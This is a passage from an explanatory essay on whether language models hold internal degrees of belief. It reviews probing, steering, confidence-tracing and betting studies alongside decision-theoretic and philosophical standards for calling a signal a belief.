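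A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for accurate confidence but doesn't use it when stating a number.

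A similarity near zero is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar ran a more convincing test. After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. But perpendicular directions can still carry related quantities, just as height and weight are correlated even though a graph puts them on perpendicular axes.

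The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated one direction in the model's activations from low to high stated confidence and another from low to high accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the similarity between the two directions was as high as +0.26 in one layer. When it asked for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity was as low as −0.63, so the direction of higher confidence pointed partly toward lower accuracy.

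Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the cause is unclear. Their combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't assume that a direction found with one prompt means the same thing with another.

### What the steering showed

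A probe can find a pattern that has no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Miao and Ungar used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations as the model writes. They gave the model the same question with prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, then made the vector from the average difference between the high-confidence and low-confidence activations.

As expected, adding this vector raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence went from 45.3% to 85.8% with strong positive steering and to 18.2% with strong negative steering. A vector from the base model also lowered the post-trained version's average from 87.8% to 11.4%. This is good evidence that the vector affects stated confidence and that post-training had not removed the model's ability to state low confidence.

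Miao and Ungar then combined the two tools. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success, with an isotonic correction fitted to known outcomes. They chose the steering strength that would, on average, produce that number as the stated confidence. Averaged over 50 ratings per question, the steered confidence had a much lower calibration error:

| Model, on mathematics questions | Before steering | After steering |
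|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These improvements don't show that the probe found the model's belief. The probe supplied the number and the steering made the model write it, so printing the probe's output should have worked about as well.

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct can find information that the model does not use as an estimate of its own success. Suppose a model solves 80% of algebra problems and 30% of geometry problems. If its activations distinguish algebra from geometry, as they surely do, a probe can learn to output 0.80 for algebra and 0.30 for geometry. As with retraining on graded answers, these numbers come from outside the model, which might hold no estimate of its own.

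Steering could help answer this objection only if researchers steered the accuracy direction and checked whether the model became more likely to answer or stated a different confidence. Miao and Ungar steered the confidence direction instead, so their results show what controls the model's stated confidence but not that the model believes what the accuracy probe predicts.

### Where stated confidence comes from

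Another approach is to trace a stated confidence back to its source. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contained a trivia question, Gemma 3 27B's answer, a line break and then a request for its confidence. The model might compute its confidence only at the end of the request, or it might compute it just after the answer and retrieve it later. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but cannot yet use the request.

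The evidence favours retrieval. Steering changed the stated confidence when applied at the line break, but not at the next position. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The drop was larger than when the activations came from another high-confidence case.

A third test prevented the final position, where the model states its confidence, from drawing on certain earlier positions. Blocking the question and answer changed the first word or digit of the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed it in about 21% of cases.

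The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the generation probabilities together explained 10%. The stored information was therefore more than a summary of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

That evaluation is a more plausible candidate for a belief than a probe's guess about accuracy, because changing it changes what the model reports. But it may already be distorted. Training that rewards high confidence could change how the network turns its evaluation into a number, or it could inflate the evaluation itself. In the second case, even a perfect reading of the activations at the line break would give an inflated value. Repeating the experiment on a model before and after reward training might show which happened.

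### Whether the model acts on the information

If an internal signal is a belief, changing it should also change what the model does. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three open models that played games with hidden information. In one game, an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer. The researchers used a probe to estimate the model's belief about the hidden information, and also asked the model directly.

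The probe was more accurate than the model's own statement in four of five tasks. To check that the probe wasn't doing the inference itself, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the raw game information. That formula came close to the probe's accuracy only when estimating the opponent's strategy, and it was near chance for harder quantities. The activations must therefore have contained more than a copy of the prompt.

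Sobotka and colleagues then steered along the probe's own direction, a kind of test that Miao and Ungar did not run. The signals had some influence on the choices, but it was unreliable. In the repeated game, steering moved the model's choices towards those it would make against the suggested opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For one model playing a form of poker, the result was close to chance.

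The models also left much of the information unused. In the repeated game, choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The models made similarly poor use of the beliefs they stated, so the unused information is not a reason to prefer the stated number to the probe's. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can find, and acknowledge that this need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

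Steering had a much larger effect in Kumaran and colleagues' study, which gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions and let it decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. However, the researchers built the steering vector from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so steering may have directly changed the model's tendency to decline, as well as any estimate of being right.

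Their other evidence avoids this problem. They measured stated confidence and generation probability before the models had the option to decline. In all four models, each measure helped predict later refusals even after controlling for the other. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations contained no further information about correctness that helped predict refusals. The decision to decline therefore seems to depend on at least two imperfect signals of confidence, not on hidden knowledge of which answers are right.

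### Stated beliefs and chosen actions

Researchers without access to a model's internals can compare what it says with what it does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted its later decision better than it predicted whether the model was right on the same trials. Stated confidence can therefore help predict what a model will do even when it is a poor predictor of whether the model is right.

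Other experiments found that stated confidence had too little effect on decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often described their uncertainty accurately but kept answering even when errors carried severe penalties. Under the 9-point penalty for wrong answers described earlier, answering improves the expected score only if the model's belief is above 0.90. If a model states 0.60 and answers anyway, its real belief may be above that threshold, or it may not take the penalty into account. The paper favours the second explanation.

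Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave its probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces after giving each at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was. Four other model configurations were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

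This result shows that the stated beliefs were badly calibrated, but not whether the model acted on them. Joshi tested that separately, using 91 captures made after Gemini had named at least two candidates for the royal piece. The captured piece was one of those candidates only 26% of the time, about what random matching would produce.

Even this doesn't show that the stated beliefs were insincere. A player might capture a queen because it is a strong piece, while believing that the royal piece is elsewhere. In one game, Gemini gave two squares 70% and 20% probabilities of holding the royal piece, captured a piece on a third square for tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. Joshi also cites a study by Pal and colleagues, which found that models' actions often conflicted with their confidence when they placed bets, used tools or faced a user's challenge.

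### Choices without known values

We can infer a belief from a choice only if we also know what the chooser wants. In a sample game from Sobotka and colleagues' study, action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, depending on the opponent's move. B is better whatever the opponent does, so choosing it doesn't show which move the model expects.

GPT-4o's decisions in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. This confidence was calculated from generation probabilities and corrected with known outcomes. If 77% was its belief, it treated an error as 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer was good. If it weighed the two equally, its belief must have been 50%. The prompt could have made it weigh errors more heavily by advising caution, or lowered its belief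 by warning that some questions might have no correct option.

Decision theorists have long known about this problem. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain rules, those choices fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale for the value of each prize. But this uniqueness depends on each prize having the same value whatever happens. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann gave the example of a man betting on whether his sick wife will survive. Money would mean less to him if she died, so he might prefer betting on her survival to betting on heads in a coin toss, even if he thought her survival no more likely.

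The same problem affects the earlier idea of offering a model a choice between a prize if its answer is right and the same prize if a red ball comes out of an urn. Let p be its belief, and suppose the prize is worth v if the answer is right and w if it is wrong. The bet on the answer is worth pv. If a fraction q of the balls are red, the urn is worth q[pv + (1 − p)w]. The model is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

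q/(1 − q) = (v/w) × p/(1 − p)

If the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to the model when the answer is right, a belief of 0.80 produces the same choices as a belief of 0.86 with a prize of constant value. The odds-ratio method removes this same distortion, with v/w (here 1.5) in place of the reward weight. More bets on the same answer would not separate v/w from p, because the choices depend only on the two combined. Separating them requires an assumption, such as that the model values the prize equally whether the answer is right or wrong.

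Bet sizes have a similar weakness. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) proposes them as a separate numerical signal of a model's confidence. At even odds, a bettor with a belief of 0.80 who values each doubling of wealth equally would stake 60% of their money. Someone who cared only about expected profit would stake everything, whether their belief was 0.80 or 0.51. We can infer the belief from the stake only if we know the bettor's attitude to risk, and it is not clear that a model has a stable one.

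### Standards for calling a signal a belief

Keeling and Street distinguish two views of degrees of belief. Behaviourists treat them as numbers we assign to make sense of someone's choices, while mentalists treat them as real internal states that help cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure a model's confidence usually have the mentalist view in mind, because they want to explain how the model works or make it honest about its internal state.

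Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, all the usual measurements might miss them. A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones might be detecting something other than belief, since Keeling and Street point out that it would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to match the truth of the statements.

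Their argument against stated confidence is less persuasive. They say a single report can't directly reveal a belief because chance affects which number the model writes. But people's reports also vary, and averaging repeated reports reduces random error. Consistent distortion is a bigger problem because averaging doesn't remove it.

In their 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein take a more practical approach. They propose four conditions for treating an internal signal as belief-like: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. The evidence so far is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

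Miao and Ungar's probe scores well on accuracy, but they did not show that the model uses the signal. Sobotka and colleagues found that the model made some use of the signal they probed, but the probe's estimates became less coherent as the games went on. They measured the correlation between how much each new observation changed the probe's estimate and how much it should have changed under the laws of probability. By the tenth round of the repeated game, this correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. The signal Kumaran and colleagues found after the answer clearly affects the model's report and appeared across several datasets and models. It would be useful to test next whether its values for rival answers are coherent.

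### If the candidates diverge

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.95 for an answer that it gives in 60% of samples. A probe outputs 0.70, the model's choices imply 0.80, and its probability of "Yes" is 0.90. If the sample frequency is the model's belief, the distortion in the stated probability is 2.54 in log-odds. The distortion is 2.10 if the belief is the probe's output, 1.56 if it is the probability implied by the model's choices, and 0.75 if it is the probability of "Yes". The largest of these distortions is more than three times the smallest, and we can't use outcomes or a better formula to determine which one to remove.

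The choice also affects whether margin removal makes sense. Generation probabilities have no margin to remove, unlike the probabilities of "Yes" for rival answers. If those "Yes" probabilities are the model's beliefs, the beliefs are incoherent, and removing the margin would replace them with probabilities the model doesn't hold.

Agreement between the candidates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because post-training can change them all at once. Tian and colleagues' results for generation probabilities suggest that even numbers taken from inside the network can be distorted.

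The model may also have no single underlying probability to recover. If its internal state has several parts, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest, its answers to "How confident are you?" and "Do you want to answer?" may depend on those parts to different degrees. The two answers could then imply different probabilities even if no incentive had distorted either. Researchers could still measure how far a particular reward shifted any one of these probabilities by comparing copies of the model trained with and without that reward, as proposed earlier for stated confidence.
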